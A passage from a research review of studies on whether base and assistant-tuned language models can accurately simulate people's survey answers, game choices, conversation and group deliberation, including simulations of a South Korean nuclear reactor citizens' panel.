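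The average TVD from the human answers, over all seven conditions, was as follows. A uniform spread scores 0.271.

| Pair | Emulation, base | Emulation, tuned | Estimation, base | Estimation, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

The base model was the better emulator in every pair and every condition. The tuned models failed mainly because they kept giving the same answer. Grief-Albert and colleagues sampled the tuned models at a temperature of 1.5, which makes unlikely words more likely. Even so, these models' answers to a question were 8 to 14 times as similar to one another as the base models' answers, measured by shared pairs of adjacent words.

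The base models had a lower TVD than a uniform spread in only 11 of the 21 combinations of model and condition, and the tuned models never did. All three base models beat the uniform spread for Democrats and the very liberal, and none did for Republicans or the very conservative. This is partly because the liberal groups gave more lopsided answers, which a uniform spread matches poorly. But each base model's error was also smaller for Democrats than for Republicans, by 0.03 to 0.04. Assistant training cannot have caused that gap, so it may be a sign of corpus leakage.

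Two results suggest that the base models did more than guess. On the Wasserstein distance, they beat the uniform spread in 20 of 21 combinations, so when they missed the right option they usually landed near it. They also captured some of the differences between groups, which uniform guessing cannot do because it treats all groups alike. Sampling error also inflates their TVD. With about 80 usable answers per question spread over four options, even a perfect simulator would have a TVD of roughly 0.07.

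Grief-Albert and colleagues calculated the TVD between each pair of the six groups (15 pairs in all), first in the human answers and then in each model's answers. The base models' distances followed roughly the same order as the human ones, with rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.75, but were only about 70% as large. The tuned models' correlations were lower, at 0.35 to 0.59, and their distances were about twice as large as the human ones. If Democrats and Republicans really differ by 0.20 on a question, a typical base model would have them differ by 0.14 and a typical tuned model by 0.40.

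In a simulated deliberation, the tuned model's conservative and liberal would start much further apart than their real counterparts, while the base model's would start too close together. The base models' shrinkage may be somewhat worse than 70%, because chance alone makes two samples of 80 answers differ by about 0.1 even when the groups behind them are identical. The correlations also call for some caution, because the 15 distances come from only six groups and the tuned 32B model ranked them almost as well as its base version (0.59 against 0.61).

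On estimation, the tuned model did better in the two larger pairs, and the 7B pair nearly tied. Claude Opus 4.6, which has no public base version for comparison, had the lowest error, at 0.142. Two of the three base models were also more accurate on estimation than on emulation, so they contained some knowledge about public opinion that did not show up when they answered as members of the public.

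### A benchmark that tuned models win

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion from far more data. They combined 20 datasets with participants from more than 130 countries, covering political attitudes, personality tests, moral dilemmas and choices between gambles, and tested 45 models on them. Their score compares a model's prediction Q with the human distribution P and a uniform spread U:

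S = 100 · (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U)).

A perfect prediction scores 100 and a uniform spread scores 0. In practice, the divisor is the average distance over a whole dataset, because the formula fails when people are evenly split. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an assistant that Anthropic released in early 2025, scored highest at 40.8. The best base model, OLMo 2 32B, scored 15.9.

Those two figures come from different families of models, so they can't show the effect of post-training. Matched pairs are more informative, and they point both ways:

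| Pair | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 13.3 | 27.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.2 | 16.6 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 15.9 | 18.3 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 13.8 | 9.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.8 | 6.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2.6 | −21.4 |

Tuning generally helped large models but hurt several small ones, some of them badly. Its effect also depended on how much people disagreed. Hu and colleagues measured disagreement with normalized entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when the answers are evenly spread. Across 13 pairs, tuning raised scores by as much as 40 points on questions where people nearly all agreed. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew, and above an entropy of about 0.8 tuning lowered scores.

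On a yes-or-no question, an entropy of 0.8 means a split of about 76 to 24. The members of the South Korean reactor panel who took a side at the start split 57 to 43, an entropy of 0.99, well inside the range where tuning makes simulations less accurate. People usually hold a deliberation because they disagree, so the average over all 20 datasets makes tuned models look better than an average over the questions people deliberate on would.

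Hu and colleagues explain the pattern by two opposing effects. In a statistical analysis of the matched pairs, tuning lowered the score by 1.7 points by making predictions less varied and raised it by 6.5 points in other ways. They attribute the gain to better instruction-following. The analysis assumes linear relationships. Hu and colleagues also questioned the base and tuned models differently, and the analysis can't separate the effect of that difference from the effect of tuning.

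### How far the two tasks explain the conflict

Hu and colleagues read the base models' opinions from first-token probabilities and asked the tuned models to state percentages. In Grief-Albert and colleagues' terms, they compared base models at emulation with tuned models at estimation. They did this to give each kind of model the method that suits it, which is a reasonable way to find the best available predictor. But because the method changed along with the model, the comparison is a poor way to find out what post-training does to simulated people.

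Grief-Albert and colleagues' figures allow the same mixed comparison, between base models' emulation scores and tuned models' estimation scores. The tuned model does better in the 14B pair (0.213 against 0.263) and the 32B pair (0.185 against 0.274), while the base model does better in the 7B pair (0.248 against 0.285). SimBench shows a similar pattern with model size, so the two studies agree much more than their headline results suggest.

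In SimBench, Hu and colleagues also measured several tuned models by first-token probabilities, as they did the base models. Each tuned model did much worse than when it stated percentages, and many scored far below zero, while the base models did reasonably well. Base models therefore did better when both kinds were measured the same way. Grief-Albert and colleagues found the same when they tried first-token probabilities on Qwen3 models of several sizes, although the 14B base model fell to about the level of uniform guessing.

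The prompts probably also hurt the base models' performance in SimBench. All models received the instruction "You are a group of individuals with these shared characteristics", followed by a description. That suits an assistant, but few documents in a base model's training data begin that way. Interview transcripts, the format Grief-Albert and colleagues used, are much more common there.

Other results from SimBench fit the idea that estimation draws on general knowledge. Across eight models, SimBench scores had a correlation of 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning. Letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference. We would expect these results from a forecaster who knows a lot about the public, but they provide little evidence of how well a model could speak as a member of the public.

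The distinction does not explain everything. A model that only has to state percentages has no obvious reason to do badly where people disagree, since "55 and 45" is as easy to write as "95 and 5". Yet the tuned models' errors grew with disagreement, by about 0.10 in TVD between full agreement and an even spread. Part of the base models' advantage on divisive questions may be an artefact, because a flat distribution is close to an evenly divided public, but flat answers from base models cannot explain the increase in the tuned models' errors. Post-training seems to make tuned models overconfident about other people's opinions as well as repetitive when speaking for those people.

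The five best models in SimBench, all of them tuned, did worse when asked about a specific group than about a whole population, and they did worst with groups defined by how religious they are. On questions about manipulative attitudes and belief in conspiracies, even these models often did worse than a uniform distribution over the answer options. Hu and colleagues suspect that post-training discourages such views. That is plausible, but their breakdown by dataset covers only these five models, so it doesn't show whether base models would do better.

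The evidence favours estimating present opinions by asking a large tuned model for percentages, though its answers on divisive questions deserve some distrust. Asking for percentages doesn't work for a simulated deliberation, because each participant has to speak as one person, which is emulation. Base models are clearly better at emulation than tuned models, but measured by total variation distance (TVD), they beat uniform guessing only about half the time. Researchers have tried to improve on that by using prompts with long backstories and by fine-tuning models on survey data.

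## Behavioural experiments on predicting choices and conversation

People in a deliberation respond to one another, unlike people answering a survey alone. If a neighbour dismisses the retired farmer's worry about the reactor, the farmer may dismiss hers ten minutes later, and a model simulating him has to keep track of that. Games and conversations test this ability better than surveys do. Researchers can stop the record of a real exchange at any point and check how well a model predicts what the person did or said next.

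### Repeated games

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 matched pairs on 10,050 decisions that people had made in four kinds of game:

- In bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that loses value every round. If they never agree, both get nothing.
- In persuasion, a seller tries 20 times in a row to talk a buyer into paying for a product that may be good or bad. The seller profits from every sale.
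- In negotiation, a buyer and a seller haggle over a price, and either can walk away and deal with someone else.
- In repeated matrix games, two players choose between two options for ten rounds. One of these games was the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The other was the battle of the sexes, where the players want to coordinate but prefer different options.

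The human participants played against language models. Those in the first three games were not told this, and those in the matrix games were told only that their opponent might be artificial.

For each decision, the researchers gave a model the rules, the person's role and the record of the game so far, followed by an unfinished line for the decision. As in the survey experiments, they read the model's first-token probabilities and rescaled them to sum to 1 over the permitted decisions, which gave a predicted chance of acceptance. The score is the Pearson correlation between these predictions and the real decisions, coded as 1 for accepting and 0 for refusing. It ranges from −1 to 1 and is about 0 when the predictions are unrelated to the decisions.

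Two filters reduced the 480 possible comparisons (120 model pairs in four kinds of game) to 235. Shapira and colleagues dropped a pair from a game if either model put less than 80% of its probability, on average, on the permitted decisions, because rescaling small probabilities gives unreliable numbers. They also dropped it if both models had correlations below 0.3, since comparing two poor predictors reveals little. Base models won 213 of the remaining comparisons. Without the filters they won 380 and lost 100, so filtering raised the ratio of wins to losses from about 4:1 to nearly 10:1 but did not create the advantage.

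Prompt format also explains some of the ratio. In the main comparison, the base models received plain text and the tuned models received their usual chat format. Base models won 5.0 to 1 when both received plain text, and 5.3 to 1 when both received the chat format, which no base model had trained on. Rewording the instructions made little difference. In bargaining and negotiation, base models won 105 to 3 when the prompt asked what a participant had decided, and 100 to 6 when it described the player as selfish. Telling a tuned model to play a difficult person may therefore not be enough to make it predict how such a person would act.

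The size of the gap between base and tuned models varied by game, which the count of wins doesn't show. It was large in bargaining, where the base version of Llama 3.1 70B had a correlation of 0.39 with people's decisions and the tuned version had one of −0.27, so the tuned version tended to predict acceptance where people refused. In the matrix games the typical difference was only 0.04 to 0.11, depending on model size. Outside the matrix games no model reached a correlation of 0.5, and even that would leave three quarters of the variation in people's decisions unexplained. The 213 wins are also far from independent, because 32 of the 120 pairs belong to the Qwen family and all the pairs predicted the same people's decisions.

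### First rounds and one-shot games

Tuned models predicted better when there was no history to follow. The table gives the number of pairs won by the base model, then the number won by the tuned model. The totals differ because the number of usable pairs varied.

| Game | All rounds | Round one | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75–4 | 32–61 | 82–4 |
| Persuasion | 32–4 | 23–30 | 31–8 |
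| Negotiation | 25–1 | 33–39 | 56–1 |

In round one, tuned models clearly won only in bargaining, but they also did better on other data. On 2,416 matrix games that people played just once, tuned models won 57 of 71 comparisons (4.1:1) and led in all 12 types of game. They also won 62 of 90 comparisons (2.2:1) on choices between lotteries, such as a 60% chance of $10 (otherwise $2) or an 80% chance of $7 (otherwise $1).

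Shapira and colleagues attribute both halves of the pattern to a *normative bias*, meaning that post-training moves a model's predictions from what people do towards what they are supposed to do. Raters approve of cooperative and fair answers, and preference optimization gives such answers more weight, as in Korbak and colleagues' formula. Real players bluff, bear grudges and retaliate, mostly once they have a history with each other. In a single round they have less reason to, so the norm predicts their choices fairly well. The tuned models' wins also count against the simpler explanation that post-training just damages a model's general knowledge of people.

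To measure the bias, the researchers calculated the Nash equilibrium of each one-shot game, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on by changing alone. The equilibrium had a correlation of 0.62 with people's choices, compared with an average of 0.41 with the tuned models' predictions and 0.28 with the base models'. This evidence fits only part of the explanation, because "normative" here covers both textbook rationality and good manners, which can call for opposite choices. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, for example, the equilibrium is to defect, which is the textbook choice for a selfish player but which a rater would hardly call cooperative.

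Base models may also have predicted the later rounds better because they made better use of the record of earlier ones. Someone who has turned down three low offers will probably turn down a fourth, and a model that has learned to continue text in character can predict this even if it has no model of grudges. In Kang and colleagues' mixture, each decision narrows down the type of player. Shapira and colleagues leave open which feature of repeated play gives base models their advantage.

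On either explanation, a tuned model may write a convincing opening statement for a member of a mini-public but predict her less accurately as the discussion goes on, which is when people change their minds. It is hard to estimate the size of this decline from games about money, in which one player's gain is often the other's loss. Moderators ask panel members to listen and look for common ground. If most members do, a bias towards approved behaviour would cause smaller prediction errors there than in haggling over a price.

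### A small effect across many experiments

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested the difference on a much wider range of behaviour. Its dataset, Psych-201, contains transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses. Each transcript covers one person's whole session, including the instructions. In one example, the participant must press E for a real English word and R for an invented one, and wrongly presses R for "seaplane". A good simulator should predict some errors of this kind.

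The researchers scored each response by the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave it, which is the quantity pretraining minimizes. They expressed the difference between a base model and its tuned version as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual values. Instruction-tuned models did worse than their base models by an average d of 0.11, and models trained to reason step by step did worse by 0.14. The base model did better in almost every direct comparison across the three families tested, Qwen, Llama and Olmo.

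These effects are very small, since by a common convention even a d of 0.2 counts as small. If the penalties followed bell curves, a d of 0.11 would mean that the two models' curves overlapped by about 96% and that a random penalty from the tuned model exceeded a random one from the base model 53% of the time. The best model, Qwen2.5-72B, had an average penalty of 1.557, equivalent to giving each real response a probability of about 21%. Choosing a base model therefore improves predictions reliably, but most of the error remains.

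The gap has grown, though. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, the average d was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept getting better at predicting people. Binz and colleagues take this as a sign that newer post-training methods move models further from human behaviour. The trend comes from a single developer, but it suggests that results on older model pairs may understate the problem for current assistants.

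Tuned models give more lopsided probabilities than base models, so they might do worse only because they are overconfident. The researchers tested this on experiments with a fixed set of options by counting how often a model's most probable option matched the person's choice. If post-training merely moved a prediction from 60/40 to 95/5, the most probable option would stay the same and accuracy would not fall. Accuracy did fall, so post-training also changes which option a model rates most probable. The test doesn't measure how much of the gap comes from this change and how much from overconfidence.

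The gap was largest in tasks about language and reasoning, but it appeared in every domain, including risky choices and economic games. This seems to conflict with the tuned models' wins on lotteries and one-shot games in the study by Shapira and colleagues, especially as Psych-201 includes some of the same game data. Much of the conflict probably comes from the different measures used. Suppose 70% of people choose one lottery and a model predicts that choice with 99% confidence. Its average penalty is 1.39, twice the 0.69 for a 50% prediction. Yet its predictions can still correlate strongly with people's choices across many lotteries, because correlation depends on whether the model gives higher probabilities to options that more people choose, even if all those probabilities are too extreme. The models also usually had earlier trials to draw on, because most sessions in Psych-201 contain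 many trials.

Binz and colleagues also tested whether telling a model about the participant helps. They put a short interview before each transcript, giving the person's age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire results where available. The effect ranged from d = −0.02 to d = 0.02 across both base and tuned models. It was negligible even in experiments on development, where age is known to affect behaviour.

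That result is discouraging for simulations that describe participants by a list of labels, but it doesn't cover longer descriptions. A transcript contains the person's earlier responses, which may help predict her next one more than her nationality does. Many of the tasks, such as recognizing words, also have little to do with background. A simulated panellist about to make her first remark has no earlier responses. Leike's page or two about upbringing and convictions also contains far more than a few labels.

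### Predicting the next remark

Choices between fixed options leave out most of what happens in a discussion. Kang and colleagues had models write the next remark in real conversations from five English-language collections: Reddit threads, two sets of chats between people and AI assistants, tourist enquiries, and trip-planning conversations between pairs of people. In the chats with assistants, the model wrote the human's side. The base model continued the transcript, while the tuned model was instructed to continue as the user. Each model wrote eight versions of every remark.

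They first measured perplexity, the exponential of the average penalty per token. A perplexity of 10 means that a model was as uncertain as if it had ten equally likely tokens to choose from. A model that matched human conversation exactly should find human remarks and its own about equally surprising. On Reddit, the results for four of the pairs were:

| Pair | Base, human text | Base, own text | Tuned, human text | Tuned, own text |
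|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.2 | 19.3 | 23.2 | 6.9 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 10.7 | 17.2 | 13.4 | 10.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 12.9 | 16.5 | 32.2 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 13.3 | 21.2 | 86.0 | 3.3 |

In all five collections, tuned models assigned lower probability to human remarks than their base versions did. Post-training lowered these probabilities only slightly for Mistral, while the two Qwen models came to assign very high probability to their own wording and very low probability to people's.

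Kang and colleagues describe the base models as close to parity, which is generous because the base models' own text was 1.2 to 1.6 times as perplexing to them as human text on Reddit, and 1.4 to 2.5 times as perplexing in chats with assistants. The models spread their probability too widely, over continuations that people seldom write. In one chat, a user asked an assistant whether it was ChatGPT 4 and got an evasive answer. The user replied "What version are you", while a base model simulating the user wrote "How can we make you the me?" Many such remarks would soon make a simulated panel's discussion incoherent.

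Two other measures compare the remarks themselves. MAUVE groups remarks with similar content and measures how closely the distribution of model remarks across the groups matches that of human remarks, with 1 for a perfect match. The Vendi score estimates how many really different remarks the eight versions contain. The table gives the range over six pairs.

| Collection | MAUVE, base | MAUVE, tuned | Vendi, base | Vendi, tuned |
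|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.96–0.97 | 0.41–0.90 | 6.2–6.5 | 3.3–5.1 |
| WildChat (AI chats) | 0.86–0.97 | 0.46–0.87 | 6.0–6.1 | 3.3–5.5 |
| LMSYS (AI chats) | 0.82–0.95 | 0.59–0.83 | 6.2–6.4 | 3.2–5.3 |
| MultiWOZ (tourist enquiries) | 0.62–0.71 | 0.35–0.75 | 4.9–5.1 | 2.3–3.9 |
| DialOp (trip planning) | 0.46–0.64 | 0.08–0.49 | 6.3–6.5 | 2.4–4.8 |

Base models scored higher than their tuned versions in nearly every pair. The exceptions were the two Qwen2.5 models on tourist enquiries, where the tuned versions had slightly better MAUVE scores and came closer to people in how often they greeted, asked or informed. Such enquiries follow a script, which suits an assistant. Deliberation looks more like trip planning, where two people have to agree on a plan, and even the base models fell well short of matching people on that task.

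Neither measure is much help in judging whether a remark suits its speaker. MAUVE doesn't take into account the conversation a remark belongs to, so shuffling all the replies among the threads would not change the score. The Vendi score has no human benchmark here, because each real conversation has only one next remark. A score of 6 could reflect more variety than people would show, and the perplexity figures suggest that some of the variety is excessive.

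In the trip-planning conversations, tuned models also brought up more of a speaker's background than people or base models did. Each traveller had a private list of wishes, which was also given to the model. When the other person opened by asking how the traveller was, the real traveller and the base model both said they were fine. The tuned model said it was in town for the day and asked for places that were "COVID friendly" with outdoor seating. Another model counted the wishes expressed per remark and found 0.9 for people, 0.9 to 1.2 for base models and 2.8 to 6.6 for tuned models. The tuned models' figure is inflated because they copied the list's wording, which the counting model could detect more easily than a paraphrase. Still, a tuned model given a farmer's life story might recite most of it in his first remark, including details such as his father's land that a real farmer would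 mention only when they came up.

### Too much agreement

In all these tests the models continued a real record, but in a simulated deliberation they have to continue their own text. Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, had three assistants, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4, write the next 30 turns of 300 real meetings and debates. Another model rated how collaborative the participants were on a scale from 1 to 10. The real continuations averaged 5.7. With a plain instruction to write human-like conversation, the assistants' versions averaged between 8.6 and 9.9 and contained far fewer interruptions, evasions and misunderstandings.

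Correcting this was difficult. When the researchers listed ten kinds of awkward behaviour and asked for them at the rate seen earlier in the meeting, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 produced them too often, with averages of 1.3 and 1.4 when they wrote one turn at a time. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on real meetings brought its average to exactly 5.7, but the resulting conversations were very repetitive. In one, five turns in a row contained only short agreement such as "Exactly" and "That's right". Kamoi and colleagues tested no base models, so their results cannot show how much of the excess agreement comes from post-training, although a normative bias would produce such agreement.

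### Choices people make and choices they endorse

Correctly predicting a person's behaviour doesn't identify the value behind the behaviour. A player who turns down a third of the money in a bargaining game may think the split unfair, want to punish an insult, or hope for a better offer next round. A model can predict the refusal from the pattern of earlier offers without distinguishing these reasons, but someone eliciting values needs to know the player's reason.

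Shapira and colleagues distinguish the choices people make from the choices they endorse, and give bluffing and retaliation as examples of behaviour people may not endorse. Base models' better predictions are evidence about the choices people make, but researchers eliciting values often want to know what people endorse. A tuned model's normative bias doesn't necessarily make it the better guide to that, because its norms come from raters judging an assistant's answers and from developers' ideas of a correct answer, and may differ from the player's own. Players in these experiments were not asked which of their decisions they stood by. A researcher could show players their decisions afterwards, ask which they would take back, and test which kind of model predicts the answers better.

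Even if tuned models did better on that test, a simulated deliberation would still need to include behaviour that people regret. A panellist who is snubbed may harden her position or leave the room, which affects what the group decides. A simulation without such behaviour could reach a compromise that the same people would never have reached in person.

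## Experiments on simulated deliberation

A model that simulates a whole discussion reads its own earlier turns before writing each new one, so errors can build up. Most experiments on simulated discussions have used assistant-tuned models, so they show how the discussions go wrong but provide much less evidence about whether tuning causes the errors.

### Drift towards a default opinion

Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) gave the first clear account of the problem in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*. They had a model play Republicans and Democrats debating gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. Their main results come from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an assistant-tuned OpenAI model, which they also used to write life stories for 40 debaters from each party. A third debater, the default agent, received only the instruction "You are an American", so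 its opinion showed the model's position when it wasn't assigned a side.

Before the debate and after each round, every debater rated the seriousness of the problem from 0 to 10, and the researchers kept these ratings out of the conversation. Across 40 debates on each topic, the default agent's ratings barely changed, while the partisans' ratings moved towards them. The default agent leaned Democratic on every topic except immigration, so the Republicans' ratings usually moved the most.

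To test whether the default agent had simply persuaded the partisans, the researchers removed it. The partisans still drifted towards the opinion it had expressed. Even two simulated Republicans debating each other became more moderate, whereas a study of party supporters in England found that people who talked only to their own side became more polarized.

Later papers describe this as drift towards the "base model's" stance, which is confusing here because Taubenfeld and colleagues use "base model" for whatever model the agents are built on, including tuned models such as ChatGPT. Jang and colleagues use the term in the same way. The main result therefore concerns the default opinion of a tuned model. The debates went similarly with Mistral 7B and Solar 10.7B, but Taubenfeld and colleagues don't say whether those models were pretrained or tuned.

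To test whether the default opinion causes the drift, Taubenfeld and colleagues changed it in Mistral 7B. They had a Republican agent answer 100 political questions 20 times each and trained the model on the 2,000 answers. Then they repeated the debates with the original life stories. All the debaters, including the Democrats, now rated climate change as less serious and illegal immigration as more serious. Training on a Democratic agent's answers had the opposite effect or almost none, depending on the topic. In the racism debate, the default agent's final rating fell from 8.4 to between 5.1 and 1.9, falling further when training could adjust more of the model's weights. Adding preference optimization lowered it to 0.4.

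This is good evidence that a model's default opinion affects every character it plays, but it does not show where that opinion came from. Most of the training was next-token prediction, as in pretraining, so a skewed pretraining corpus could presumably have the same effect.

Other debate studies partly support this picture. Yun-Shiuan Chuang and colleagues reported that simulated agents tend to converge on scientifically accurate information, and Taubenfeld and colleagues later extended the finding to questions that science can't settle. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including the assistants GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek R1, and again found that Republican agents shifted towards the Democrats. But like-minded agents running on Llama 3.2 hardened their views on some topics, as people often do.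 These debates used more specific questions, and a separate model scored the speeches, which may explain the difference.

### A Korean mini-public

Jang and colleagues ran a more demanding test with six assistant-tuned models. They gave each model 640 Korean personas with short life stories, balanced by sex, age, education and region. The personas first chose between two positions on each of eight policy questions from two national surveys.

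The answers from GPT-6-sol, the OpenAI assistant that the researchers used most, differed from the public's by an average of 29 percentage points across demographic groups. Measured by question, the six models were off by between 23 and 31 points. GPT-6-sol was also no better than chance at identifying which groups were more supportive than others. It got the direction right in 49 of 110 comparisons and wrong in 51.

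Giving GPT-6-sol personas with a sex, age, education and region reduced its average error per question from 41 points with no persona to 30. Adding a life story didn't reduce the error further; it was 31 points. This seems to count against Leike's plan to describe each participant in a page or two, but the comparison is imperfect because Leike's participants would write about what had shaped their own views, while these life stories belonged to constructed personas.

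The researchers then put six agents in a room, three on each side, and had each speak once in each of three rounds. After every round, the agents privately answered the survey question again. As a control, the same agents gave *sealed monologues*, in which they spoke three times but saw only their own earlier turns. The table gives the percentage choosing the first position on the seven questions with enough disagreement to fill a balanced room. All columns except the last are for GPT-6-sol.

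| First position, against the alternative | No persona | Personas, survey | After debate | After monologue | Real public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment, not growth | 100 | 90 | 95 | 95 | 68 |
| Penalties, not voluntary efforts | 18 | 43 | 42 | 33 | 54 |
| Climate adaptation, not energy transition | 1 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 70 |
| Renewables, not recycling technology | 100 | 12 | 25 | 24 | 51 |
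| More childcare, not better teaching | 100 | 79 | 93 | 97 | 58 |
| Tax benefits, not cash | 0 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 56 |
| Easier home loans, not reserved housing | 49 | 98 | 95 | 93 | 53 |

Most rooms that began evenly split ended close to unanimous. On six of the seven questions, rooms ended with similar splits whether they began divided or unanimous for either side. In the most extreme case, GPT-6-luna's agents all began by preferring better teaching and all ended up preferring more childcare.

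The table also shows that, on climate adaptation and renewables, GPT-6-sol without a persona took one side almost every time. Its personas mostly took the other side, and the rooms ended up there too. If the Assistant's default opinions were shaping the debate, the rooms should have ended nearer the no-persona answers. The pull seems to reflect the model's predictions of what these particular Koreans think. Those predictions could come from the corpus, post-training or both.

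### What changes a simulated mind

The sealed monologues ended with almost the same split of opinion as the debates. In five of the six models, the average difference was less than half an agent per room. Depending on the model, 41% to 50% of agents changed sides in debates and 39% to 44% did in monologues. Other participants had some effect in individual rooms, mostly on the question about penalties, but agents mostly changed their minds without them.

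Retaking the survey can't explain this alone. When GPT-6-sol's agents retook it without speaking, 16% of answers changed, but the rooms stayed close to an even split. The rooms shifted away from an even split only when the agents wrote something before retaking the survey.

Agents' own statements strongly affected whether they changed sides. When Jang and colleagues added a line to the first speaking prompt restating the agent's starting position, the share of GPT-6-sol agents that changed sides fell from about half to 1% or less. In the other five models, it fell to between 1% and 27%. In a separate run, GPT-6-sol agents opened by arguing for an assigned side, and none left it. When the researchers hid the agents' own turns during the private survey, 47% changed sides. Hiding an ally's turns had no such effect.

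A reader could not detect any of this from the transcripts. Two other models scored the debates on justification, respect, concern for the common good and how well speakers responded to one another. Debates in which nobody changed their mind scored at least as high as the others on everything except concern for the common good. A reasonable-looking discussion would therefore give users who read a simulated mini-public's discussion, as Leike imagined, only weak evidence that the participants had influenced one another.

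### The Shin-Kori panel

The same researchers compared simulations with the South Korean panel that considered whether to resume building two Shin-Kori reactors. For each model, they built 498 agents from the recorded age, sex, province, occupation and party of people who answered the first survey. The agents read a short summary of each side's case, then debated in groups of six. The table shows the percentage who favoured resuming construction, among those who took a side.

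| | Start | After reading | After debate | After monologue | Debate, position restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 | 51.4 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 | 52.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 | 43.2 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 | 51.8 |
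| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 | 52.8 |

All six debates ended with a majority for halting construction, whereas the real panel recommended resuming it. Debate reversed the majority only for GPT-6-luna and Qwen-3.8-flash. With the other four models, most agents already favoured halting after reading the summaries, and GPT-4.1-mini's agents moved towards the panel's view while debating.

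Restating each real person's first answer brought the results closer to the panel, and five of the six models then ended above 50%. However, the simulation was mostly returning information that the researchers had put into it. When an agent's own answer differed from the restated one, the agent ended on the restated side at least 88% of the time.

When asked directly, all six models correctly identified the panel's recommendation to resume construction, so a lack of knowledge does not explain their failure. Giving the plant a fictional name brought no model more than two points closer to the panel.

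Another test varied the stated source of an argument. Each agent read a case against its current position that was labelled as its own last turn, an expert's view or another participant's view, or had no label. Between 81% and 93% of agents switched sides when the argument was labelled as their own, but only 10% to 57% did so when it was labelled as another participant's. In every model, fewer agents switched with the participant label than with no label.

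But the real panel is an imperfect benchmark. Its members spent three days with experts and moderators, while the agents exchanged three short rounds of remarks. The panel's figure also held steady at 59% even though many members changed their answers, with the share of undecided members falling from 35.8% at the start to 3.3% at the end. The committee did not release individual answers from the later surveys, so Jang and colleagues could not check how many people switched sides.

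There was no human version of the sealed monologue either. People who spent an afternoon writing alone about a reactor might also change their minds. The match between debates and monologues shows that simulated peers had little influence, but it doesn't show how much influence real peers had. The clearest failure is that the simulations changed the panel's majority view, which real deliberation left unchanged.

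### When other participants do matter

In other experiments, simulated peers had much more influence. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) had groups of ten agents discuss subsidies for electric cars over 20 rounds, using six commercial assistants. In one condition, the agents had firm personas on opposite sides. Without discussion, every agent stayed on its side for all 20 rounds in each of the five models tested. With discussion, GPT-4.1's agents remained in two separate camps, but only 60% of Claude Opus 5's agents stayed on their assigned side.

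The two controls differ, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the monologue result. The control agents in Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues' study answered a questionnaire but wrote no statements, like the Korean agents who answered the survey again without speaking. Those agents also left their rooms roughly balanced. The prompts in the car study also reminded agents of their own recent opinions, which probably worked like a restated position. Both sets of results fit the idea that agents change their opinions when they write new arguments, and that reading others' arguments sometimes adds to the effect.

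The task matters too. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, used a logic puzzle in which players decide which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Each agent began with a real participant's answer. Of the human groups in which everyone spoke, 51% reached full agreement. The matching agent groups did so 85% of the time with a DeepSeek assistant in chat mode and 96% of the time in reasoning mode.

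When Shao hid the other agents' messages, agreement in chat mode fell from 87% to 31%, so it depended heavily on those messages. In reasoning mode, agreement fell only from 100% to 91%, and all the groups that still agreed had the right answer. Agents that can solve a puzzle alone will agree without talking, but this cannot fully explain the agreement in reasoning mode, because 74% of the reasoning groups agreed on a wrong answer when ordinary words replaced the familiar letters and numbers on the cards.

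Reading alone can also shift agents' opinions in odd ways. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) compared five assistant-tuned models with America in One Room, a 2019 event at which 526 American voters studied and discussed policy. The voters' hostility towards the other party fell by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 10 after the event. In most simulations, the agents read briefing material but did not talk. Hostility rose by 0.50 with GPT-5.1, fell by 1.04 to 1.42 with three other models, and hardly changed with DeepSeek V3.

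Wali and Tayyab then replaced the political briefing with articles on pasta, gardening and chess. Simulated hostility still fell by 0.75 with both models tested, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, more than three times the change in people who had deliberated. A simulation can therefore appear to reduce hostility without any relevant information. Adding simulated discussion brought GPT-5.1 closer to the human result but increased Gemini's change from 6.5 to 18 times the human change.

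### Which failures tuning might explain

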